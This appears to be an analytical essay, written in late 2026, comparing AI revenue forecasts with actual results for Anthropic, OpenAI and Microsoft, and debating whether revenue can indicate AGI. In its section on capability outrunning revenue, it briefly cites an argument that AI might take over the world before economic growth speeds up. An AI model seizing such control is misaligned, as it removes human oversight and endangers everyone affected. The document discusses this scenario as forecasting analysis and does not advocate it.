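Aschenbrenner's second forecast, which extended the doubling "very naively", was that a big technology company such as Google, Microsoft or Meta would reach a $100 billion run rate from AI in mid-2026. None of them publishes its total AI revenue, but Microsoft's accounts make it very unlikely that the forecast came true. Lilly (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Bet Pays Off As Azure Hits $100B Amid Xbox Slump*, reports that Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, had reached $100 billion of annual revenue by July, including ordinary storage and computing. Microsoft also sells AI outside Azure, such as the Copilot assistant in its office software, so Azure's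 total isn't a strict upper limit on its AI revenue. Still, for Microsoft to have met the forecast, its AI sales would have had to be about as large as Azure's total.

*Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Azure's revenue was $33.2 billion in the September quarter, up 48 percent from a year earlier. That is much slower than doubling every six months.

Part of this miss came from rounding. Revenue that doubles every six months from $10 billion in early 2025 reaches $80 billion in mid-2026 and $100 billion only in the autumn. At the same growth rate, the $2 billion that OpenAI had in February 2024 becomes $64 billion in August 2026. This unrounded projection almost exactly matches the revenue of the leading developer, Anthropic, which had $65 billion at the end of July. The match was partly luck, because Aschenbrenner based the projection on OpenAI's figures,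 and OpenAI had only a little over $40 billion by then.

To show that $100 billion was plausible, Aschenbrenner imagined a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paying subscribers spending $100 a month on an AI add-on. That would be about 117 million people paying $140 billion a year. ChatGPT now has over 100 million paying users, so his guess about how many people would pay for AI was reasonable, but his guess about price was much too high. Even if all of OpenAI's $50 billion came from those users, each would pay less than $500 a year, compared with $1,200 in his example.

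Aschenbrenner was more accurate on chips. He predicted that Nvidia's revenue would exceed $200 billion in 2025, while bank analysts expected $120 billion to $130 billion. Its revenue was about $216 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Investment in AI matched his forecasts more closely than AI sales did, as one would expect if companies were buying chips ahead of demand.

### AI 2027 and the 2025 survey

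*AI 2027* projected that OpenBrain, its fictional leading AI company, would have a revenue run rate of $18 billion at the end of 2025 and $55 billion at the end of 2026. OpenAI had the highest actual run rate at the end of 2025, about $20 billion, and Anthropic passed $55 billion months before the end of 2026. Anthropic would still be ahead of the forecast, though by less, if the cloud companies' share of its sales were deducted.

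The scenario also gave OpenBrain $45 billion of revenue for all of 2026. In Manifold's prediction market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, traders at one point gave this a 70 percent chance. Anthropic needs less than $12 billion in the fourth quarter to reach that total, after taking in $17 billion in the third.

Revenue was one of the better predictions in *AI 2027*. It ran slightly ahead of the scenario, while the AI Futures Project estimated in February 2026 that AI progress as a whole was moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. For example, the scenario expected a score of 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. The scenario also expected AI to be speeding up research inside the AI companies more than it was, although much of that gap arose because the group later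 decided it had overestimated the starting point.

The 2025 survey shows a similar split between benchmarks and revenue. The median participant was almost exactly right about two benchmarks, one of machine learning research problems and one of very hard mathematics, and somewhat too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. The same participants underestimated revenue by almost half. One participant later reviewed their full set of forecasts and reported having been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

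If revenue closely followed the abilities that benchmarks measure, forecasters who were right about the benchmarks should have come closer on revenue. Their error suggests that revenue in 2025 also depended on other things, such as how quickly customers adopted the models or whether a model was reliable enough for paid work, which benchmark scores may not show. Revenue also beat the forecast in 2025 while several measures of capability fell behind it, so high revenue is weak evidence that capabilities are ahead of schedule.

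Revenue may still have contained useful information that the other measures lacked. The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines during 2025, when benchmark progress fell short of expectations but revenue did not, and shortened them again in April 2026 after coding agents improved faster than it had expected. A forecaster who had relied more on revenue might have avoided these revisions. This is only one episode, and the group also changed its mind for reasons unrelated to revenue.

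The survey's error has two parts. The organizers told participants that the three companies' combined run rate was $4.7 billion, but this used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied growth of 3.4 times from the stated figure, while revenue actually grew about 4.8 times from the true one. The total error is therefore

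30.4 / 16 ≈ (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.8 / 3.4) ≈ 1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 1.9

The outdated starting point therefore contributed about as much to the error as the underestimate of growth. Epoch AI thinks confusion between annualized and full-year revenue was a minor problem, because the survey gave participants annualized figures and only two of the 33 written explanations were clearly about the full year.

The median forecast underestimated growth mainly because Anthropic's run rate grew tenfold. OpenAI's grew 3.6 times, from $5.5 billion to about $20 billion, which was close to what the median forecast implied for the three companies together. If Anthropic had grown only as fast as OpenAI, the three would have ended 2025 with a combined run rate of about $25 billion instead of $30.4 billion.

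### Straight lines against judgment

Extrapolation and judgment conflicted most clearly in spring 2026, when a reader asked the AI Futures Project to forecast Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue at the end of the year. The group replied that extending straight trend lines gave $100 billion for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI, but that this was hard to believe because Anthropic had less computing power than OpenAI and would probably need much higher margins.

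The extrapolation has held up better than the group's objection to it. Anthropic's latest run rate is about 1.6 times OpenAI's, almost the same lead as in the extrapolation. Growth at a constant percentage rate from $9 billion at the start of the year to $100 billion at the end would have put Anthropic at $67 billion at the end of October, when it was at $81 billion. OpenAI is about 10 percent below its own extrapolated run rate. The group correctly identified the mechanism, since margins did rise sharply, but was wrong to treat such a rise as improbable.

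Epoch AI had similar success when it extended Anthropic's revenue growth of about 10 times a year and OpenAI's of 3.4 times, and projected that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in mid-2026. Anthropic seems to have done so a few months earlier, around the end of March, when its run rate was about $30 billion and the two companies' combined run rate was about $55 billion. Part of the difference in timing could come from the companies' different ways of counting partner sales.

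These examples make extrapolation look better than it is, because they come from a period when growth happened to hold steady or speed up. A fairer test uses two rules that a forecaster could have applied to You and Bye's combined figures at the start of each year. One assumes that revenue will grow by the same multiple as the year before, and the other assumes that it will double, which would already be extraordinary for most companies.

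| Year | Run rate at the start | Forecast from repeating last year's growth | Forecast from doubling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion | $21 billion | $4.2 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion | $20 billion | $13 billion | $30 billion |
| 2026 | $30 billion | $141 billion | $60 billion | $131 billion so far |

Projecting that revenue will grow at the previous year's rate has been slightly more accurate than projecting that it will double, with an average error of a factor of about 1.7 compared with about 2. Repeating the previous year's growth rate gave a projection that was too high by a factor of about three in 2024, when the rush after ChatGPT's launch had ended, and too low by a factor of 1.5 in 2025. It has been close in 2026. Doubling gave projections that were too low in all three years, by factors of 1.5 in 2024, 2.3 in 2025 and at least 2.2 in 2026.

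Extrapolations seem to have done better mainly when they used more history. Aschenbrenner measured OpenAI's growth over six months, and the 2024 forecast above extrapolated from a single year that included a product launch. The more successful trend lines for Anthropic and OpenAI used about two or three years of growth. A longer record reduces the influence of an unusual year, but it also makes forecasters slower to notice a real change. The OpenAI trend line was accurate from 2024 until September 2026, then was off by about a fifth within two months.

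### Doubts about whether revenue will cover investment

Skeptics have often argued about AI revenue without forecasting it. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, made the best-known argument of this kind in 2023. He took Nvidia's annual chip sales, then about $50 billion, and doubled them to include the other costs of data centers. He then doubled the result to allow a 50 percent margin for the companies using the data centers. Those companies would need $200 billion of revenue to pay back a year's investment. Cahn repeated the calculation in 2024 and got $600 billion. Longterm Wiki summarizes Sequoia's view as a revenue shortfall of more than $500 billion.

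Exponential View estimates that annual revenue from generative AI has since approached the first of these figures. But investment has grown too. Longterm Wiki puts the largest cloud companies' planned spending on AI infrastructure at about $700 billion for 2026, which would require $1.4 trillion of revenue to recoup at the same 50 percent margin. The gap between required and actual revenue is much wider in dollars than in 2023, even though revenue has grown a great deal.

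Cahn's calculation shows how much revenue investors need, but it doesn't forecast sales growth, so it doesn't prove that they will lose money. A data center earns revenue for several years, so comparing one year's sales with the full cost of new construction is too harsh while sales are multiplying. This year's spending could pay for itself if the market grew to $600 billion within two years, but much of it probably couldn't if growth stopped at $200 billion.

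In a similar estimate in 2025, the consultancy Bain calculated that by 2030 the industry would need $2 trillion of annual revenue to fund its computing, and would be $800 billion short even on favorable assumptions. That leaves about $1.2 trillion of funding, six times the size of the generative AI market in August 2026, so the shortfall that newspapers treated as a warning is compatible with revenue growing by more than half every year until 2030.

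In 2024, Goldman Sachs published a report on whether companies were spending too much on AI for too little benefit. Its most skeptical contributor, the bank's head of stock research Jim Covello, doubted that AI would solve problems valuable enough to justify about a trillion dollars of investment. He was questioning the return on that investment, so the growth in sales since then doesn't refute his view.

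Ed Zitron instead doubted a specific figure, Anthropic's $30 billion run rate, which the accounts later supported. It is still unclear whether developers can sell AI at a lasting profit, since neither company made an operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. For timelines, profitability matters mainly because losses could cut off funding for better models. It is weak evidence of how capable the models are, since a very useful product can lose money when competitors keep its price down.

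### Projections for 2027 and later

The target dates of several well-known forecasts have not yet passed. The table shows the growth still needed to meet them, using about $35 billion as OpenAI's revenue for 2026.

| Projection | Level | Starting point | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, leading developer's recurring revenue by mid-2027 | $100 billion | $81 billion | 1.4 times |
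| *AI 2027*, leading developer's run rate by the end of 2027 | $140 billion | $81 billion | 1.6 times |
| Altman, OpenAI's run rate by the end of 2027 | $100 billion | $50 billion | 1.9 times |
| OpenAI, revenue in 2028 | $100 billion | $35 billion | 1.7 times |
| OpenAI, revenue in 2029 | $125 billion | $35 billion | 1.5 times |
| OpenAI, revenue in 2030 | $280 billion | $35 billion | 1.7 times |

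The revenue forecasts for a leading developer once seemed the most extreme. *Comments on "AI 2027"* called $140 billion in 2027 implausible, noting that OpenAI did not expect to pass $125 billion until 2029. The AI 2027 team replied that OpenBrain stood for whichever company was ahead, not OpenAI specifically, and agreed that $140 billion would be too high as an ordinary median forecast. The distinction matters because Anthropic could reach $140 billion on time with growth far below its usual pace, while OpenAI would need to almost triple its revenue in thirteen months.

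The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025), which helped to write *AI 2027*, worked out how OpenAI might reach $100 billion of recurring revenue by mid-2027. FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* describes this path as plausible but uncertain, with several bottlenecks. The company was more skeptical about OpenAI's own plans. In Gradient Flow's *OpenAI's $125B Claim*, it called $125 billion by 2029 "highly implausible in practice". OpenAI would now need to grow only 1.5-fold a year to reach that figure.

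FutureSearch's forecast of total revenue was about right, but it was only partly right about where the money would come from. It expected AI agents to drive growth in a fast scenario and API sales to contribute little. Agents did drive Anthropic's growth, but customers mostly paid for them through metered use, which is the channel FutureSearch had expected to contribute little.

OpenAI raised its ambitions as its sales grew. In November 2025, Altman hinted that revenue could reach $100 billion by 2027 (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*), a year earlier than the company had planned. By February 2026, OpenAI was projecting more than $280 billion for 2030 (Fortune, 2026). All its projections require growth well below its past rate of about threefold a year, but well above the zero growth of October and November. Two or three more flat quarters would make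 Altman's date impossible to meet and the company's target of $100 billion in 2028 very hard to meet.

### How far the record can be trusted

The forecasts in the first table are not independent. Four of the ratios well above 1, including both of Anthropic's cases for 2026, depend at least partly on Anthropic's growth, which surprised even its own managers. Most of the forecasts close to 1 depend on the tripling of revenue at OpenAI, which grew steadily. The table is in effect two tests, so counting each row as a separate test would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

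The sample is also biased toward well-known forecasts. People still discuss *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* partly because events have stayed close enough to them to keep the comparison interesting. Someone who predicted in early 2024 that OpenAI would keep growing as fast as it had in 2023 would have overestimated its late-2026 revenue many times over. Few people now quote such forecasts, or forecasts that AI sales would peak in 2024. Leaked company targets have a different bias, since executives choose what to tell investors and may prefer either an exciting number or one they can safely beat.

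The AI Digest survey is the best protected against this problem, because its organizers fixed the questions in advance and scored everyone's answers. But its participants were an unusual group, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI finds it striking that even this group expected too little revenue. The general public would probably have done no better, but one question about one year can't show that believers in short timelines always underestimate revenue.

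None of the forecasts that have come due covered more than about two years, whereas revenue would have to triple every year for about six years to reach the size of the world economy. An error of a factor of two is tolerable over one year, because if revenue grows fourfold a year, the error shifts the date at which revenue reaches a given level by only six months. But overestimating growth by a factor of two every year would make a forecast 64 times too high after six years.

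## Whether enormous revenue would require transformative AI

The argument's second premise is that above some level of revenue, AI must be doing a large share of the world's work. Even people who doubt this tend to grant the converse, since a company whose AI could do nearly any job could presumably earn trillions of dollars soon afterwards. But a forecaster who starts from a revenue curve has to infer the AI's abilities from its revenue.

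### The case for the premise

Kokotajlo defends the premise by asking what it would take for a company like Anthropic to earn $10 trillion a year, about 8 percent of gross world product. Firms in almost every industry would have to use Claude and get a lot of value from it. If Claude still lacked some major skill that people have, it couldn't do the jobs that need that skill, and the remaining markets would probably be too small to produce that much revenue.

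Low prices make this argument stronger. Employers will usually switch to AI only if it costs less than a person, so a dollar of AI revenue tends to replace more than a dollar of wages. If AI did the work for half the price, $10 trillion of revenue would replace work that now costs $20 trillion, which is Erdil's estimate of what employers worldwide pay for all remote work. At a fifth of the price, the same revenue would replace $50 trillion of work, or about three quarters of all labour income. The calculation leaves out revenue that doesn't replace anyone's work, such as advertising.

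Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth 30 trillion* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates the size of its market in a similar way, by counting all the work its models could complete. The company's estimate is $30 trillion, so $10 trillion would be a third of the total.

Supporters sometimes overstate the case. The forecaster who predicted AGI between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028 assumed that if one developer earned about a tenth of gross world product, the whole industry would probably earn 50 to 100 percent of it. But in August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was about a third of Exponential View's estimate for the industry. If the leader kept that share and earned $10 trillion, the industry would earn about $30 trillion, roughly a quarter of today's gross world product. That would still be an enormous change, but it would leave much more room for people to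 keep working.

### Large revenue without general ability

Walmart has annual revenue of about $700 billion and Toyota about $330 billion, and neither is close to building AGI. Both figures are far above $100 billion, the lowest revenue at which the same forecaster thought AGI might appear. Defenders of the premise reply that Walmart captures spending that would happen anyway. If its sales doubled next year, shoppers would probably have moved from other stores, since people wouldn't suddenly buy twice as many groceries.

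This reply only partly works, because AI revenue also comes out of existing budgets. A firm that buys Claude instead of hiring a programmer moves money from wages to software, much as a shopper moves spending from one store to another. The more important difference is that Walmart needs shops and trucks to win customers, while Anthropic needs a model that can do some of the programmer's work. Walmart therefore shows that we can infer little from revenue in the hundreds of billions until we know what customers are buying. It is a much weaker counterexample at $10 trillion, about fourteen times its sales.

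The $100 billion threshold will soon be tested, since Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October. If Anthropic passes $100 billion while its research still depends more on people than on Claude, the bottom of the forecaster's range was too low.

Oil is a harder case for the premise. The world uses about 100 million barrels a day, worth about $2.6 trillion a year at $70 a barrel, and nearly every industry depends on it. AI could likewise earn trillions by being useful almost everywhere, while people direct the work and supply the skills it lacks. One critic makes a similar point by asking whether tractors would have counted as AGI for people in the Middle Ages. But the oil industry took many decades to grow that large, and AI would have to do so in a few years to fit a short timeline.

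AI might also excel in a few well-paid fields and remain weak elsewhere. In a reply to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert, 2026), Yarrow Bouchard asks, "Can narrow AI not make a lot of money?" Another critic imagined models better than almost any human engineer, doctor or lawyer that were still bad at comedy, manual work or improving AI. The critic guessed that the world already spends about $10 trillion on such expertise, and that a developer without competitors could collect much of it.

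AI could earn enormous revenue from a few fields, but reaching $10 trillion a year would take more. Software developers earn roughly $900 billion a year worldwide, so AI revenue would have to equal the total pay of about eleven professions of that size.

Manual skill matters less, because AI without it could still reach $10 trillion in revenue if half of what employers pay for remote work went to AI. So $10 trillion doesn't require AI that can do every job. But this gives little support to the view that AI will remain an ordinary technology, because AI that had taken over half of all remote work would already be transforming the economy. It would also be close to AGI, if AGI means matching people at most cognitive work.

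### Reaching $10 trillion quickly or slowly

In the most damaging counterexample, models little better than today's earn trillions after another decade, as more firms adopt them and build products around them. Kokotajlo accepted that AI not very different from today's might reach $10 trillion in revenue this way. If so, revenue that high doesn't by itself imply AGI.

Kokotajlo may have conceded too much. To grow from $81 billion to $10 trillion in ten years, Anthropic's revenue would have to rise about 62 percent a year. The trillion-dollar industry that You and Bye expect from models that stopped improving is a tenth of $10 trillion, spread over several companies. But Kokotajlo's concession allows for some progress, and ten years of small improvements could add up to a lot.

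Kokotajlo then proposed a narrower claim, that slightly better versions of current AI couldn't explain Anthropic or OpenAI reaching $10 trillion by 2029. There would be too little time for developers to build products around those models, for existing firms to reorganize, or for newer competitors to overtake them. A drop-in replacement for human professionals would avoid much of this delay, because employers could give it work much as they would a new remote employee.

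The narrower claim is more convincing because it relies on ordinary technologies spreading slowly, which history supports well. Even people who expect slow diffusion, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, could accept it. They would presumably add that even AGI couldn't bring in $10 trillion by 2029, so the situation the claim describes will never arise.

The claim also gives little advance warning. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about 4.6-fold a year to reach $10 trillion by the end of 2029, and that rate is near the top of the range its recent figures support. By then, people could see AI's effects directly and wouldn't need to infer them from revenue. A forecaster who wants evidence in 2027 needs a weaker version of the claim: the faster revenue grows compared with what diffusion alone could produce, the more likely it is that the models are improving.

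### The circularity objection

Another objection accepts the premise but denies that it can support a forecast. The objector restated the argument as follows:

1. Anthropic's revenue is growing tenfold a year.
2. On this trend, it will soon reach $10 trillion a year.
3. To earn $10 trillion a year, Anthropic will need to achieve AGI.
4. Therefore, Anthropic will achieve AGI.

The objector compared this to arguing that a puppy must be a mutant super-puppy because it has doubled in size over the past few weeks. On that trend, it will outgrow Clifford, the giant red dog of children's books, which only a mutant super-puppy could do. A 5-kilogram puppy that doubled in weight every month would weigh more than five tonnes after ten months, so its owner should conclude that it will soon stop doubling.

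The problem is that the forecast of $10 trillion already depends on AGI. If Anthropic can't earn that much without AGI, every future in which it does is also a future with AGI, so

P($10 trillion) = P(AGI) × P($10 trillion, given AGI)

Suppose Anthropic could earn $10 trillion by 2029 only if AGI arrives by then. A skeptic who gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving in that time, and Anthropic a 40 percent chance of earning that much if it does, must put the chance of that revenue at 2 percent. Pointing to the trend line won't persuade the skeptic, who expects the trend to break because AGI probably isn't coming. Anyone who believes the trend must break without AGI already accepts the logical equivalent, that an unbroken trend would mean AGI had arrived. A supporter therefore needs evidence that the trend will continue. Under this premise, the same evidence must also support AGI's arrival,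 so the supporter might as well present it directly as evidence for AGI.

Bouchard objects more broadly to extending any trend without explaining what causes it, and quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who compares such predictions to "being told a wizard did it". Schubert thinks the burden of proof lies with people who expect very long timelines, because those timelines would require revenue growth to slow dramatically. But growth slows dramatically at nearly every fast-growing company, so expecting a slowdown like that doesn't seem to need special justification.

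The circularity objection is strongest if only AGI could earn $10 trillion, because anyone forecasting that revenue would be assuming AGI. If models like today's could earn that much through wider adoption, a forecaster could expect the revenue without assuming AGI, and the argument would not be circular. But reaching $10 trillion would then not show that AGI had arrived.

Another participant replied that the circularity comes from the word "AGI". Without it, the argument is that revenue measures how fast AI is improving, and that at this rate Claude will take over huge parts of the economy within a few years. The objector welcomed this rewording. It turns the argument into an ordinary forecast, which people can dispute by questioning whether the improvement will continue.

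The reworded argument still assumes that AI becomes more general as it becomes more useful. Josh You made this assumption explicit when he replied to a critic who had extrapolated the sales of a sandwich chain. He said that if the chain grew as fast as Anthropic at Anthropic's size, that would signal dramatic economic change, but not AGI.

A second reply is that AI, unlike a puppy, has a known route to a far larger size. Experience with other dogs shows roughly when a puppy will stop growing, whereas AI could in principle do all the work that people do in the economy. The objector accepted this difference as well, but it shows only that AI revenue could become enormous, not that it will. Many young companies could in principle sell to everyone on Earth, but growth slows at almost all of them long before they do.

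Past growth can still be evidence that AI will automate most work, without circular reasoning, if such growth is more likely when AI will do so than when it won't. A puppy's early doubling in size isn't evidence that it will grow unusually large, because ordinary puppies double in size too. If it were still doubling every month at eighteen months old, its owner would have good reason to suspect that it wasn't an ordinary dog.

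### What another year of tripling would show

You and Bye contrast two possibilities: AI could mature and fill its markets like other technologies, or it could go on to automate and transform the whole economy. Bayes' rule shows how new evidence should change the odds between them:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence, if AI automates most work) / P(evidence, if AI matures)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will automate most work, which is odds of 1 to 4. The forecaster also thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has a 60 percent chance of at least tripling over the next year if AI is on that path, and a 20 percent chance if AI is maturing. If revenue at least triples, the forecaster multiplies the odds by 60/20, or 3, to get 3 to 4. This raises the probability that AI will automate most work from 20 to about 43 percent.

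The table extends the example to slower growth and to forecasters who start from other probabilities. All the numbers are illustrative guesses.

| Combined revenue over the year | Chance if AI automates most work | Chance if AI matures | New probability, starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least triples | 60% | 20% | 14% | 43% | 75% |
| At least doubles but doesn't triple | 30% | 30% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
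| Less than doubles | 10% | 50% | 1% | 5% | 17% |

If revenue less than doubled, the forecaster who started at 20 percent should drop to about 5 percent. Before the year begins, the average of the three possible updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is, is exactly 20 percent. A forecaster who confidently expects the next year of revenue to strengthen the case for automation should therefore raise the probability now.

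The example avoids the circularity objection because it uses only revenue that companies have already earned. The skeptic who starts at 5 percent doesn't have to believe that revenue will ever reach $10 trillion. Another year of tripling revenue should raise that skeptic's probability substantially, to 14 percent, but AI would still be more likely to mature.

The result depends heavily on how likely tripling would be if AI were maturing. The record of earlier companies this size suggests 20 percent may be too high, while the two developers' recent growth and Anthropic's compute contracts suggest it may be too low. If the chance were 50 percent, tripling would multiply the odds by only 1.2 and raise the probability from 20 percent to 23. The 60 percent figure is also debatable, because AI that eventually automates most work might first go through several slow years.

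Two years of tripling would multiply the odds by nine if each year counted as separate evidence, raising the probability from 20 percent to 69 percent. That probably overstates the effect, because one cause, such as the spread of coding agents, could explain both years. However, tripling is harder to explain as ordinary growth when revenue is larger. From $131 billion, one tripling would take the combined run rate to about $390 billion, and two would take it to about $1.2 trillion.

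The latest figures give little reason to raise or lower the odds. If growth continued for a whole year at October's pace of about 2.6 times a year, it would fall in the middle row of the table, where the odds don't change.

### Capability ahead of revenue

Modest revenue also doesn't prove that AGI is far away. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* argues roughly that it does. The commenter contrasts headlines about AGI by 2027 with a projection that Anthropic would earn $34.5 billion that year, when Microsoft was earning about $250 billion, and says that AGI should look "far scarier". The projection was much too low, since Anthropic earned nearly that much in the first nine months of 2026. But even an accurate projection wouldn't have ruled out AGI by 2027.

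In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argued that AI might take over the world before economic growth sped up. The essay discusses forecaster Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. Under that definition, AI could be transformative while hardly anyone was using it.

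AI research is the most likely place for capability to get far ahead of revenue. The AI Futures Project's model describes three steps that don't directly involve outside customers: AI takes over coding at a leading developer, then becomes good at choosing research directions and experiments, and eventually makes the human researchers obsolete.

In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive within a year of an Automated Coder, and a 60 percent chance that it would arrive within three years. Suppose an Automated Coder arrived when the leading developer was earning $500 billion a year, and revenue tripled over the next year. Superintelligence could then exist while the developer's annual revenue was $1.5 trillion, little more than 1 percent of gross world product.

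The developer might even choose to earn less. Compute used to run AI systems that do research brings in no money from customers, so a company whose systems were very good at research would have reason to serve fewer customers. Its revenue could stall just as its research sped up, and outsiders would find it hard to tell this from weak demand.

AI capabilities have already advanced somewhat ahead of sales. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because the model could break into widely used operating systems and browsers. Anthropic initially limited access to just over 40 organizations to give defenders a head start. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic had deployed the model internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the announcement.

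Axios also quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying in late January that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the code written at Anthropic. The company's run rate was then between $9 billion and $14 billion. His statement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people may still have decided what to build and checked the results. A six-week delay is also short compared with most timelines.

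OpenAI's goals don't require it to earn enormous revenue before it has an automated AI researcher. In October 2025, Altman called having one by March 2028 an "internal goal" but said OpenAI might fail to reach it, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. If OpenAI met that goal and reached $100 billion of revenue by the time Altman has suggested, it would have an automated researcher while its revenue was roughly a thousandth of gross world product.

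Some forecasts of research automation don't use revenue. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) relies on the growth of computing power and progress in algorithms. Its median date for AI to automate more than 99 percent of AI research and development is late 2032. Very weak sales could delay that date by leaving less money for computing power, but the model doesn't require revenue to reach any particular level.

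In the comments on its *Q1 2026 timelines update*, the AI Futures Project suggests that revenue might give outsiders a sign of an Automated Coder if AI coding income seemed about to surpass the combined income of all software engineers. But this sign could come too late or never. If AI did all of today's programming at a fifth of the human price, it would earn only about $180 billion. The lower price would increase demand, but demand would have to grow fivefold for AI to earn as much as developers do now.

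Revenue would have more time to catch up if research automation led to slower progress than the AI Futures Project expects. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report arguing that even millions of virtual researchers might not quickly produce a technological singularity (a period of explosive progress), because some work can't run in parallel. For example, if an experiment takes a month and the next one depends on its result, adding researchers won't make the second experiment start sooner.

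Some economists expect even extremely capable AI to have modest economic effects. Schubert describes a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists to imagine AI that by 2030 outperforms top people in research, coding and leadership and handles nearly all physical tasks. They still projected economic growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050. Schubert suspects that they hadn't fully absorbed the scenario. If the economists are right, AGI could exist for years without producing the enormous revenue that is supposed to indicate its arrival.

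## Whether revenue understates or overstates the value AI creates

Suppose an AI tool is worth $100 a month to one user, $25 to a second and $12 to a third, and its maker charges $20. The first two buy it, so revenue is $40. Consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay, is $80 for the first user and $5 for the second, or $85 in total. If the maker cuts the price to $10, the third user buys it too. Revenue falls by a quarter, to $30, while the total value to users rises from $125 to $137.

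| Price | Buyers | Revenue | Consumer surplus | Total value to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | 1 | $90 | $10 | $100 |
| $20 | 2 | $40 | $85 | $125 |
| $10 | 3 | $30 | $107 | $137 |
| Free | 3 | $0 | $137 | $137 |

Revenue is highest at a price of $90, where the tool helps the fewest people. Revenue never exceeds total value in this example because nobody pays more than the tool is worth to them. But real buyers can misjudge what they are getting, and one firm's gain from AI may be another firm's loss. Revenue can therefore overstate the value AI creates as well as understate it.

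### Estimates of consumer surplus

About eleven in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing, so OpenAI earns only a little advertising revenue from them, however much they gain from using it. Competition also moves value from developers to customers, because a developer that cuts prices to keep up with a rival collects less for the same work.

In their first estimate, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson found that Americans gained about $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned roughly $7 billion from it in the United States that year. On those figures, the companies collected about 7 percent of the total value.

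Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, describe the method in detail. They asked American users of AI whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for a payment. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The economists then fitted a curve to the answers:

P(accept an offer of p dollars) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β ln p)))

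Here α and β are parameters fitted to the data. The median valuation is the payment that half of users would accept, and the mean is the area, up to $500, under the curve showing the share of users who would refuse each payment.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that the payment people demand to give up a tool measures their surplus rather than the tool's full value, because they would no longer have to pay for it. The first user in the example would save $20 by giving up the tool, so would ask for $80 rather than $100.

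In March 2026, the mean was $124.50 a month. Multiplying by the estimated number of users aged 18 to 64 gives the yearly total:

$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion

The same calculation gave $116 billion for July 2025. In the lab's latest survey, from July 2026, the total rose to $183 billion, 58 percent more than a year earlier. All of the increase since March came from additional users, and the average value per user fell slightly.

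Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the surplus with estimated worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion in 2025. Their July 2025 estimate of the surplus for American users alone is about eight times that much. The comparison leaves out sales to businesses, which bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. It is good evidence that revenue understates the value consumers get from AI, but it doesn't measure how much a firm gains from a coding agent.

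### Weaknesses of the surveys

A small group of people accounts for much of the estimated surplus. The median user in March 2026 wanted only $11.40 to go without AI for a month, less than the price of a basic subscription. About 12 percent of respondents turned down even $500. If each of them counts as $500, they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 mean. Their true valuations could be much higher, which would make the estimate too low. But some may have refused because they disliked the question or didn't take it seriously, and each such refusal adds far more to the mean than a typical answer does.

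The offers were also hypothetical, and people may answer differently when they have to go through with the deal. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2018) compared the method with experiments in which participants really had to give up Facebook. The AI study leaves such a check to future work. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the surplus doesn't indicate how much developers could earn by charging everyone.

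Other weaknesses are less serious. The respondents came from an online survey platform and may be keener on technology than most AI users. A month may also be too short a period to ask about, since losing AI for a year could harm someone more than twelve times as much as losing it for a month. The economists argue that biases like these probably affect every wave of the survey, so the growth in surplus is more reliable than its level.

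The survey's biggest limitation as evidence about timelines is that it measures the value of all AI tools together. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave similar valuations, and people who used several tools didn't value AI significantly more than those who used one. This suggests a typical user could switch tools without losing much. A frontier developer can charge only for its model's advantage over the alternatives, which may be small even when AI as a whole is worth a lot.

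### How much of an innovation's value the innovator keeps

The economist William Nordhaus found that American companies kept very little of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarizes his study. He estimated that innovators kept about 7 percent of the benefit in the first year, and that their extra profits then shrank by 20 percent a year as patents expired and competitors copied them. Society goes on benefiting as those profits shrink, and he put the innovator's share over the whole life of an innovation at about 2.2 percent.

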